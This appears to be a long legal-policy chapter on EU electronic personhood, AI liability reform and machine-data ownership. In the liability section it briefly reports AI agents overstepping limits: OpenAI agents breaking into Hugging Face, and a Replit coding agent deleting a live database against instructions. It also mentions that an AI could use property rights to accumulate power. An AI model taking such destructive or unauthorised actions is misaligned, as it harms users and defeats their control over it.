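"Of, for, and by the People: The Legal Lacuna of Synthetic Persons" takes as its main precedent the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to support the price of tin. The Council ran out of money in 1985, with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that only the Council was liable. Lawmakers can prevent electronic persons from leaving creditors unpaid in the same way by specifying in advance who pays when an electronic person's fund is empty. If they name the manufacturer, though, the result is ordinary liability, and the electronic person only adds a step.

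### How the EU dropped the idea

The Commission did not take up electronic personhood in its AI strategy of April 2018. The High-Level Expert Group, which Muller had joined, urged policymakers in June 2019 not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. That November, the separate expert group on liability also opposed the status, which it found unnecessary, and preferred to change the rules on liability. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* reported that the group would present its report to the Legal Affairs Committee, where the idea had started. The group reasoned that harm from even a fully autonomous system can almost always be traced to a risk that some existing person or company took, and that new duties for people would handle the remaining cases better than creating a new category of legal person.

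On 20 October 2020, Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to adopt recommendations on AI liability by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. MEPs wrote that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They also advised against legal personality for AI in a resolution on intellectual property the same day. Less than four years earlier, an attempt to delete paragraph 59(f) had failed by 28 votes.

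The AI Act of 2024 does not mention electronic personhood. Its duties fall on providers, deployers, importers and distributors, all of which are people, companies or other organisations. This omission is consistent with the earlier rejections of the idea but adds little to them, because the Act is mainly about safety before and during use, which legislators can regulate without deciding who pays compensation.

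### A shopping agent under the 2017 definition

MEPs had also asked for a common European definition of the robots their rules would cover, and paragraph 1 listed the characteristics the definition should consider. Here they are, applied to the kind of AI agent people use in 2026 to buy things online.

| Characteristic in paragraph 1 | The shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and trades and analyses those data | Yes: it reads offers and exchanges messages with sellers |
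| Learns from experience (optional) | Partly: it can keep notes on the user's preferences, but the model underneath usually stays the same |
| Has "at least a minor physical support" | No: it has no body and runs on servers in a data centre |
| Adapts its behaviour to the environment | Yes: if one shop has sold out, it tries another |
| Is not alive in the biological sense | Yes |

The agent fails to meet the definition only because it has no body. A lawyer could argue that the servers are its physical support, but then every program would meet that criterion. If the user gives the same order through a small household robot running the same model, the robot does meet the definition, even though the purchase and the risks are the same.

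Yet recital AG describes this agent closely. It refers to machines that "choose their counterparts, negotiate contractual terms, conclude contracts" and decide how to carry them out. Delvaux had included the passage in her 2016 draft. It was one of the better forecasts in the resolution, but the definition would have excluded most of the systems the passage described. Software was already buying and selling shares by itself in 2017. Samir Chopra and Laurence White had discussed contracts made by programs in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), so MEPs could have found a definition that didn't require a body.

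MEPs were less accurate about the law. They thought such machines "make the traditional rules inapplicable". Suppose a café owner asks an agent to order 20 kilograms of coffee, and the agent negotiates with a wholesaler's software and orders 2,000. The wholesaler demands payment, and the owner refuses to pay for the unwanted coffee. The company that sells the agent points to its terms of service, and the developer of the underlying model says that it only supplied a component. MEPs had worried that a victim would find no responsible party, but here there are several, each with a reason to blame another.

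Existing law generally treats the order as the act of whoever set the program to work, in this case the café owner. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law included this principle in its 2024 model law on automated contracting, which countries can adopt. Under the model law, a seller also cannot rely on an order that the buyer could not reasonably have expected if the seller knew or should have known this. The wholesaler would therefore probably lose if the café had bought 20 kilograms every month for years. If the agent were an electronic person, the wholesaler would have to check the size of the agent's fund before every sale.

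Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the airline refused to honour what the chatbot had said. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay. The case was small, but the defence was much like the one Bryson and her colleagues had predicted.

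### The question returns with AI agents

Since 2025, AI agents have revived the question, partly with a new argument. In 2017, electronic personhood was meant to ensure that victims were compensated. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that an agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, and a court could threaten to take these away. This could work even if the agent were not conscious.

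Nobody knows whether it would work. Today's agents mostly pursue goals that users give them, and a fine won't deter an agent that doesn't care about keeping its money. The AI Frontiers commentary, which is sympathetic to the idea, concedes that the effect on AI behaviour is unclear and that today's language models probably should not be legal persons. It also mentions the danger that a very capable system could use its property rights to accumulate power.

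The proposals closest to becoming law take the more familiar route of company law. In July 2026 Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, proposed an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. According to Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026), an AI agent would run the company's daily business, and the company could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each AIC would have one human or corporate member, and the scheme would start in a supervised trial. Stan also points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the proposal as one of the first formal legal frameworks for purchases and sales by AI agents.

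Argentina's government has sent its congress a bill for "non-human corporations", in which human shareholders would be optional. A human would still be responsible for the debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). BusinessDay reports that the bill would recognise the company, not the AI that runs it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to the plan, and President Javier Milei's office replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that Harari himself had praised limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions.

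Both plans keep a human or an ordinary company somewhere in the structure, which the 2018 signatories had found missing. Keeping one makes the plans more practical than paragraph 59(f) but less radical, since they amount to companies with an unusual manager.

In Europe, Brensing (2026) argued in May for bringing AI systems into the law through companies, as a precaution given how uncertain their future is. A pilot with limited companies in the EU is under development, but national law may restrict what it can test. In Germany, for example, the managing director of a limited company must be a human, so an AI system could recommend every decision but not formally take it. Brensing's initiative is private, and Parliament's 2020 rejection still stands.

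Companies that cost almost nothing to create also bring back the problem of empty funds. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks who ends up paying. An owner can split a business into many entities, each with little money. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 jobs, ten of them go wrong and cause €100,000 of damage each, and the law requires €1,000 of capital per job. A single company would hold €1 million, enough to pay all the victims. If the owner puts each job into its own entity, the ten entities that caused harm have only €10,000 between them, so the victims recover 1% of their losses.

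A shared fund for a whole category of robots, as MEPs suggested in 2017, would prevent this trick because every victim would claim from it. It would not solve Zucca's other problem, which is that many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once. If all 1,000 jobs went wrong, the damage would be €100 million and the fund would cover 1% of it. Zucca concludes that what matters most is whether the model's developer has a reason to prevent defects, and that developers now bear only a small part of the harm.

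Several American states have ruled out AI personhood, starting with Idaho in 2022. Idaho's law also covers animals and the environment, and its supporters were mainly worried about personhood for the environment. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have followed. AI Frontiers counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights before, but they prevent judges from recognising any. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has announced a bill to confirm that an AI cannot be a person or a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill targets the same abuse that worried the Economic and Social Committee in 2017.

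Newer bills go further by taking a position on the moral question. Legislators in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin have proposed declaring that AI systems are not sentient and banning them from marrying or owning property. A legislature cannot settle by vote whether a machine is conscious, but it can ban AI systems from owning property without answering that question, since the ban works the same whether or not they are conscious.

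Scholars now mostly treat company-like status and human-like rights as separate questions. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, compare keeping AI systems as objects with making them "fictional" persons like companies or "non-fictional" ones like humans. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both kinds of personhood. They reject human-like rights because they think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and company-like status partly because people could lose control of the systems. Like the 2017 resolution, they recommend human control and registration.

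## Liability for damage caused by autonomous systems

In 2017, MEPs raised the idea of electronic persons because they doubted that ordinary law could compensate people harmed by robots. They wanted the EU to deal with liability first, but the revised Product Liability Directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, nearly ten years later. The Commission withdrew its other proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

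### Fault, product and strict liability

Under fault liability, the victim must show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. If a supermarket mops its floor without putting up a warning sign and a customer slips, the supermarket pays because it should have warned people.

Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. If the handle of a new kettle breaks and boiling water scalds the owner, the manufacturer has to pay even if it runs its factory well. The owner only has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn.

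Strict liability in its purest form requires neither fault nor a defect. In Germany, the keeper of a car must normally pay if it injures a pedestrian, even if the driver did nothing wrong and the car worked perfectly. The keeper bears the risk because they benefit from putting a dangerous thing on the road. Product liability is also strict, since victims need not prove fault, but they must prove a defect, which is often hard.

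An EU directive has harmonised product liability since 1985. Member states have their own rules on fault-based liability and, outside a few sectors, on other kinds of strict liability.

MEPs thought that existing liability rules would not cover damage caused by robots with unforeseeable, learned behaviour. In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament wrote that the 1985 Product Liability Directive covered only "manufacturing defects", and only if the victim could prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them (recital AH). It also said that the traditional rules "will not suffice" because they would not make it possible to identify who should pay compensation (recital AF).

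A robot lawnmower might work well for a year, then learn a shortcut across a neighbour's path and injure a child. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the mower went on sale, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences help makers of machines that learn, so MEPs had found a real weakness in the directive.

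European policy discussions of the late 2010s overstated the gap in liability law. The 1985 Product Liability Directive covered bad designs and missing warnings as well as manufacturing faults, because it treated a product as defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A robotic mower that could learn to drive at children was therefore arguably defective when it left the factory.

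### The expert group's report of November 2019

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, made up of law professors and other specialists, was less alarmed than MEPs. It found that national laws already gave victims "at least basic protection", but that some victims with good claims might still lose because AI systems are complex and opaque, change through updates or learning, and are open to cyberattacks. The group recommended adjusting the rules.

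*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) recommended strict liability for operators of technology that could typically cause significant harm outside private spaces. This would cover an AI-driven robot on a public street but not a robot vacuum cleaner at home. The operator is whoever controls the risk and benefits from the technology. There can be two operators, as when a bus company runs driverless shuttles whose developer keeps changing the software remotely. The report would call the bus company the frontend operator and the developer the backend operator, and would hold the one with more control liable. The idea of a backend operator describes today's AI companies well, since a chatbot's developer runs it on its own servers and can change it overnight. But the strict liability rule would rarely apply to a chatbot, because the experts were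 thinking of physical danger in public places.

One proposal for less dangerous systems was that a company that gives an employee's job to an autonomous system should be liable for the system's mistakes as it would be for the employee's. This rule would suit AI agents well, since companies use them for work that employees used to do.

The remaining proposals dealt mainly with evidence. Victims would generally still have to prove what harmed them, but courts could make this easier after weighing factors such as how likely it was that the technology contributed, how far anyone could reconstruct what it had done, and how serious the harm was. If a company broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, it would have to prove that the breach was not the cause.

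Producers would also have to build in logging of what the system did, where this was proportionate. If a shuttle braked hard for no visible reason, a passenger broke a wrist, and the shuttle had kept no record, the court would presume that the missing data would have proved the passenger's case. The bus company could then recover the compensation from the manufacturer that had left out the recorder.

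### From the 2020 resolution to two bills

Parliament took up the operator's liability in October 2020, in the resolution drafted by Axel Voss that also rejected legal personality for AI. It proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems pay for damage even without fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain serious non-material harm, and that they be required to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would pay only if at fault, but they would have to prove that they had been careful. No operator could avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

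MEPs now wrote that the well-functioning liability rules needed specific adjustments but not a complete revision. This position was much closer to the experts' view than to recital AF. MEPs also asked the Commission to clarify whether digital content and services counted as products.

Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) warns that the first tier's strict liability for every frontend user, including non-experts, may be disproportionate. A small clinic could be liable for an error in diagnostic software that none of its doctors could have noticed. Compulsory insurance would have spread the cost among clinics, but they would still have paid for errors that only the developer could fix.

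The Commission left out strict liability for operators when it published two proposals on 28 September 2022, and promised only to review the question some years later. The first proposal revised the product liability directive. The second, the AI Liability Directive, concerned claims based on fault and had two main tools:

- **Access to evidence.** A court could order a company to hand over documents about a high-risk AI system if the victim had a plausible claim.
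- **A presumption of causation.** If the victim proved that a company had broken a duty of care, and that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could presume that the breach had led to that output. The company could try to disprove it.

Suppose an employer ignored a recruitment tool's instructions on checking its data, and the tool rejected a qualified applicant. The applicant could show the breach and the rejection, but would need to look inside the software to prove that one caused the other. The presumption would have let a court infer that link without such proof. For systems that were not high-risk, it would have applied only where proving the link was excessively difficult.

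### The new Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, became law in October 2024. It covers software, including AI systems, whether sold inside a device, installed separately or run online as a service. According to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, it treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, as IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) points out, so a free chatbot is not automatically exempt.

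Several provisions directly address the worries of 2017. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. Manufacturers can no longer argue that a defect arose after sale if it came from an update, or from a missing security update, while the software was still under their control. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. If a case is too complex for the victim to prove fully, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

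The experts' other proposals fared less well:

| Proposal in the 2019 report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operators of risky technology in public spaces pay without fault | No general EU rule; national law decides |
| Producers pay for defects that arise through updates | In the new directive |
| Producers cannot argue that nobody could have known of the defect | Not in the directive; the defence remains, though states may restrict it |
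| Missing logs count against the defendant | No such rule, but a refusal to disclose evidence counts against a manufacturer |
| Courts ease the burden of proof for opaque technology | In the new directive, for product liability only |
| Destroying someone's data can count as damage | In the new directive, for private data only |

The new rules cover products that companies first sell or put into use after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. This cutoff matters less for AI than for cars or kettles because AI developers replace their models every few months. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date can bring an older product under the new rules.

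Member states have to turn the directive into national law by the same date, and some will be late. In June 2026, Jones Day still listed draft bills from countries including Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and that the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry had only sent out a draft for comment, and no government bill had reached the Austrian parliament by 4 December.

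If a member state is late in putting the directive into national law, its own residents are worse off, because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. A person in Austria harmed by a faulty app, for example, could not then rely on the directive directly against the developer. An Austrian court would have to apply the existing 1988 act and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

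EU member states may not make their rules stricter or looser than the new Product Liability Directive unless it allows them to. Even so, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts differed on the defence for undiscoverable defects, on non-material damage and on the disclosure of evidence. The outcome of an AI case is likely to depend on these points.

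### How the AI Liability Directive failed

The second proposal hardly moved for two years. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, legislators paused it until they adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed it for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Frattone points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a Paris summit at about the same time.

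Parliament was divided over the proposed AI liability directive. In May 2025 its Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. On 3 December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee, which had started the debate ten years earlier, voted by a large majority not to challenge the withdrawal in court. According to Luca Bertuzzi's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (2025), centre-right opposition was decisive, and progressive MEPs gave way to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

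There were good reasons to drop the proposal. Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, argues in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that it did not address the hardest question, who is at fault when an opaque medical system harms a patient. Its presumption would have helped only victims who had already proved fault. Duffourc thinks national courts can adapt their fault rules and that harmonisation might work better if it grew out of their experience. Frattone, who regrets the withdrawal, also finds serious flaws. Vague terms such as "excessive difficulty" would have produced different results in different countries. The proposal also seemed to exclude harm from human decisions based on AI advice, even though people often follow such advice without checking it.

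The strongest argument against withdrawing the directive is that nothing replaced it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) that fines punish companies without compensating victims. Victims also struggle to get evidence. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit-scoring company keep its formula secret from a woman who wanted to know how it had rated her. Court orders to disclose documents would have helped in cases like that, and they are probably the most useful thing lost with the directive.

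In an argument aimed at business, Voss told MEPs that Europe has "27 different liability laws", according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. But the proposed directive would have changed only procedure, so a company selling AI in several countries would still have needed lawyers in each.

Incidents with AI agents have brought the issue back. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a plenary debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green MEPs called for a new liability law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well. The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. Jozef Síkela, speaking for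 the Commission, blamed national governments, which had shown "big reluctance" over the old proposal.

Van Sparrentak had identified a gap. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and an experimental agent may not meet either condition. The directive also allows only natural persons to claim, so a company could not use it to seek compensation for damage an agent caused to its systems.

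### Three cases under current law

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and then spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. If this happened in the EU with a chatbot released in 2027, the new directive would cover this type of harm, because it covers medically recognised psychological damage. The patient would still have to show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

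The company could argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

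A newspaper prints what a columnist wrote, while a chatbot composes its answer for one person, and its developer trains it to handle dangerous requests safely. A harmful answer therefore looks more like a malfunction than a misprint, and a court could reasonably treat it as a malfunction. The directive does not settle the question. A patient who lost on this point would have only national law to rely on, and would usually have to prove that the developer had been careless.

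The doctors in Seattle could not see the man's ChatGPT conversation, so they never knew exactly what answers he had received. A court can order a company to disclose a record only if one exists. The logging rule proposed in 2019 would have helped, because a missing record would have counted against the company.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy a laptop and it deletes ten years of family photos. The new directive covers the destruction of private data and drops the old €500 threshold for property damage. The owner could claim the cost of recovering the photos, but if there was a free backup, there may be no loss to compensate. If the photos can't be recovered, the owner can be compensated for their sentimental value only where national law allows it.

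The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, excluded data from compensation only if it was used "exclusively for professional purposes". The final text drops "exclusively" for data but keeps it for other property. So a freelance photographer who uses one laptop for work and family can claim if a defective charger burns the laptop, but probably not if an agent deletes a folder she uses for both.

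Businesses have no claim under the directive. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to change nothing. The data turned out to be recoverable. Otherwise he would have had to rely mainly on his contract, and software contracts usually limit what the seller owes. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, such as when an agent books the wrong flight or makes a bad investment, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes.

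The directive does not cover damage to reputation, so anyone defamed by a model's output must use national law, which can work quickly. In September 2025 a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, to stop spreading Grok's false statement that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. German courts can issue such orders without proof that the company was at fault.

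Damages are harder to get because they usually require fault. The developer did not write the chatbot's sentence, may not have known about it, and can point to a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes. The victim's best argument is that the developer left the error in place after a complaint. The result could differ in countries with other defamation rules.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done little in any of these cases. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, which general chatbots normally are not. It would have let courts presume that a proven fault caused the system's output, but a defamed person can easily show the output and struggles to prove the fault. A September 2024 study for Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software. Without such changes, the directive would have helped the rejected job applicant more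 than most people harmed by a chatbot.

### Whether liability was the right place to start

Liability was a sensible starting point for policymakers who did not know what AI would look like, because a court looks at what went wrong, while a safety regulator has to decide in advance which systems are dangerous. MEPs had robots in mind, but much of the law they asked for also works for chatbots.

Liability reform was not quick. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* describes a shift in EU strategy from civil liability to risk-based compliance rules. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, overtook the liability project and then delayed half of it until the political mood had changed. Liability also works poorly for small harms spread across many people. If a chatbot gives a million people slightly bad advice, few will notice and almost none will sue.

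Recital AF was right that the old rules needed changing, and legislators have changed them, but the reason MEPs gave was mostly wrong. They expected victims to be unable to find the responsible party. In the cases above, the company was easy to find, and the hard part was proving that it should pay or that the law recognised the loss. Recital AE also noted that the existing rules already applied to damage caused by robots.

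MEPs overlooked the simpler question of whether software was a product under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, partly because they were thinking about robots, which are physical objects and so were clearly products. Lawyers had argued about software for decades, and the question was already in Parliament's own records. In 1988 the Commission had told an MEP in a written answer that the directive did apply to software, but that answer did not bind the courts. Asking for a law to settle the question would have been a smaller and more useful request than asking for a directive on robots.

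Recital AF's prediction could still come true in one situation, where someone downloads an open model, builds an agent with it, runs it on rented servers under a false name and disappears. The agent's victims would then have nobody to sue, even if it did exactly what its owner intended.

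## The proposed ownership right in machine-generated data

The European Commission's *Building a European data economy* (2017), published on 10 January, five weeks before the robotics vote, raised the same doubts about liability for robots. Its boldest idea, raised as a question, was to give whoever owns or leases a machine an exclusive right over the data it records.

Suppose a dairy farmer buys a milking robot. The robot records how much milk each cow gives and how often she comes to be milked, and sends the readings to the manufacturer's servers. In 2017 nobody owned such readings. Copyright protects creative work by people, and a sensor makes no creative choices. Trade secret law protects only information that a company takes steps to keep secret. But a manufacturer that ran the servers could stop the farmer from passing the readings to an independent feed adviser.

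The Commission was concerned that most companies analysed their data in-house and shared little, so others could not build new services on it. It was also concerned that manufacturers had become "de facto" owners of the data and could therefore impose unfair contracts on weaker customers.

One possible answer was a data producer's right, which would let the owner or long-term user of a device use its non-personal data and decide who else could. The farmer could then sell the feed adviser a licence and sue anyone else who used the readings, including people who had no contract with the farmer. Exceptions would give the manufacturer and public authorities some access. The Commission listed this right as one of six options and committed to none of them.

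### Who wanted the right

In *Data Property*, Hugenholtz (2017) traced the idea to the car industry and a group of German legal scholars. Its political champion was Günther Oettinger, the German commissioner responsible for digital policy until the end of 2016. In a newspaper article in October 2016, he called data the "gold of the future" and complained that nobody knew whether a car's data belonged to the carmaker, the car's owner, the maker of the sensors or no one. Supporters also feared that American companies, especially Google with its self-driving car, would take valuable European data for free. German industry was divided, and its main federation, the BDI, opposed a property right in data.

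Carmakers might not have liked the result, since the Commission's version gave the right to the person who owned or leased the car. Kerber (2017), in *Rights on Data*, found this choice surprising because the Commission's own staff had treated the question as open. A carmaker that expects to profit from the data may sell the car for less, in which case the carmaker, not the buyer, has invested in the data.

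The Commission's economic forecast was too optimistic. It expected the EU's data economy to grow from €272 billion in 2015 to €643 billion in 2020 if the right laws were in place in time. Its 2020 data strategy put the 2018 figure at €301 billion, excluding the United Kingdom. The new laws were not in place by then, so the lower figure doesn't refute the forecast, but growth had been far too slow to reach €643 billion by 2020.

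### Objections from lawyers

Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, doubted that anyone could say what the proposed right would cover. Machines record data continuously, so the protected object might be an hour of readings, a second of readings or everything from one finished process. A court would have to identify that object before it could decide whether someone had copied it. It would also have to decide who owned the data, although different companies may own, run and pay for the same machine.

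The right would also have overlapped with copyright. A film shot with a digital camera consists of machine-generated data, so the camera's operator could have claimed rights against the film's producer. The Commission's staff hoped to avoid this by protecting only the code, meaning the string of ones and zeros, not the information in it. They took the distinction from Herbert Zech, a law professor in Basel, who explains it in an article with the same main title as the Commission's paper, *Building a European Data Economy*. Under this distinction, a rival could not copy the file that records a cow's milk yield, but the yield itself is a fact that anyone could use.

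Hugenholtz replied that anyone who copies a digital film also copies its ones and zeros, so the overlap with copyright would remain. Zech had a better answer to the worry about monopolies over facts, because he would have let others measure the same thing themselves. That works for the weather, since anyone can put up a thermometer, but not for a past milking that only one robot recorded.

Hugenholtz's last main objection was that the right could restrict freedom of expression. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that restricts the flow of information must show that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. He thought the Commission could not show this for machine data, which scientists and investigative journalists need. The Commission was also proposing a copyright exception for text and data mining by researchers, and a new right without a matching exception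 would have cancelled part of it. Legislators could have solved that by adding the same exception to the new right. A more serious problem was that nobody had proposed a workable definition of what the right covered.

### The economic case

Wolfgang Kerber, an economist at the University of Marburg, asked what problem the right would solve. Authors have exclusive rights partly because they might write less if anyone could copy their books, but nobody in the debate had claimed that companies were collecting too little data for a similar reason. Companies can keep data on their own servers and sell services based on it, as Google does when it targets advertisements without showing advertisers its data. Kerber accepted that collecting data costs money and that some kinds of data might need more protection, but he saw no general shortage of data.

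The other argument for the right was that clear ownership would help companies trade data. Kerber found that the few existing studies identified other obstacles, such as weak demand, missing standards, difficulty in setting prices and a shortage of skilled staff. Buyers also need to know how the seller collected the data and whether it is accurate, and an ownership right does not give them that information. Kerber acknowledged that if buyers often leaked data to outsiders, sellers might need a right they could enforce against people they had no contract with.

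Ownership would not have protected the weaker party either. A manufacturer with market power could use the sales contract to transfer the farmer's right to itself, as the Commission's staff had acknowledged. Kerber thought it more promising to give people access to data in particular sectors, with rules designed for each. He warned against making such access too broad, since companies collect data partly because they can keep it to themselves.

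In April 2017, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich proposed a way round the problem of unequal contracts. Zech reports that it recommended a "targeted and non-waivable" right of access for the user of a device. The farmer could demand the readings whatever the contract said, and either analyse them or hire someone to do so. The manufacturer could go on using them too, because several people can use the same data at once. Bird & Bird's *Data ownership in the context of the European data economy* (2017) also proposed a new right, which Zech describes as non-exclusive.

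A public consultation on the Commission's paper closed on 26 April 2017, and a few months later Hugenholtz wrote in *The "Data Producer's Right"* (Wolters Kluwer) that the right no longer seemed high on the agenda. In April 2018 the Commission reported that respondents did not favour an ownership right and cared more about how to organise access. *Data access and control in the area of connected devices*, a study published that year by the European consumer organisation BEUC, also argued against any ownership regime and for access rules.

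### What happened with the database right

The EU had already created a similar special right in 1996, for the makers of databases, partly out of fear that American companies would dominate the market. It protects a database if its maker has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents. Open Future's *The argument against property* (2021) describes this right as a blueprint for treating data as intellectual property.

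In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice limited the database right in four cases about betting companies that had used lists of football matches and horse races without permission. The court held that money spent on creating data, such as deciding which teams play on which day, does not count as investment in a database. A computer-generated airline timetable is therefore unprotected. Hugenholtz thought investment in radar or satellite readings might still count, because those machines record facts instead of creating them.

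The Commission reviewed the EU's database right in 2005 and found "no proven impact on the production of databases". A second review in 2018 reached a similar conclusion. The American database industry had grown considerably without such a right. The comparison is rough because the two markets differ in many other ways, but the Commission itself used it to measure the right's success. Abolishing the right was one of the options in 2005, but the EU kept it. Repeal would have required a new directive, and every member state would have had to remove a right it had created under an earlier one. Hugenholtz expected a data producer's right to be just as hard to remove. That was a good reason to require strong evidence before creating one, and supporters had very little.

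### The Data Act

The Commission proposed the Data Act in February 2022, and the EU adopted it in December 2023 as Regulation 2023/2854. It has applied since 12 September 2025. Most of the ideas from January 2017 survived in some form.

| Option in January 2017 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Guidance on contracts about data | The Commission published some in April 2018 |
| Technical standards for identifying and exchanging data | The Data Act has rules on interoperability, and standards bodies are filling in the details |
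| Default contract rules and a check on unfair terms | Unfair terms on data that one business imposes on another are not binding |
| Access for public bodies and science | Public bodies can demand data in cases of "exceptional need" |
| Data producer's right | Dropped |
| Access in return for payment | Companies that users choose can get data for reasonable compensation |

Under the Data Act, the manufacturer must give the dairy farmer the robot's readings on request, free of charge, in a common machine-readable format and, where possible, in real time. Robots that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must be designed to give the farmer direct access where this is feasible. The farmer can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to the feed adviser, who may have to pay for it. A contract cannot take these rights away, so the Max Planck Institute's main demand became law.

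Under the Data Act, neither the farmer nor the adviser may use the data to develop a competing milking robot, and the largest online platforms, such as Google, cannot receive it through the Act's sharing rules. The manufacturer can keep to itself what its own algorithms work out from the readings, such as a score for each cow's risk of infection, which may be worth more than the readings themselves. But under the Act the database right does not cover data from connected products, so a manufacturer cannot use that right to refuse access.

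Enforcement began slowly. In Germany, a law making the Federal Network Agency responsible for complaints took effect only on 30 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

### Whether exclusivity came back

Article 4(13) of the Data Act allows a manufacturer to use the robot's non-personal data only under a contract with the user. Some legal scholars see this as a form of exclusive right. The farmer's permission works much like a licence, and the farmer, as the device's owner or lessee, is the person the Commission called the "data producer" in 2017.

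The resemblance is limited. Article 4(13) binds the company that holds the data, and an outsider who obtains the readings does not need the farmer's permission just because the farmer owns the robot. The manufacturer may also get the farmer's permission without paying for it. Most farmers will sign a contract that lets the manufacturer use everything, because they need the robot. Kerber had predicted the same outcome for the data producer's right.

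The rule may do more to preserve the manufacturer's control over the data than the farmer's. Only users can start the sharing, so a researcher who wants data from 10,000 milking robots has to persuade thousands of farmers to ask for it. The manufacturer has contracts with all of them and so holds all the data. In a 2022 paper on the draft law, Kerber expected the law to miss its objectives for reasons like these. The farmer is clearly better off than in 2017, but the Data Act does much less for anyone who needs data from many machines.

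### The amendments of 2026

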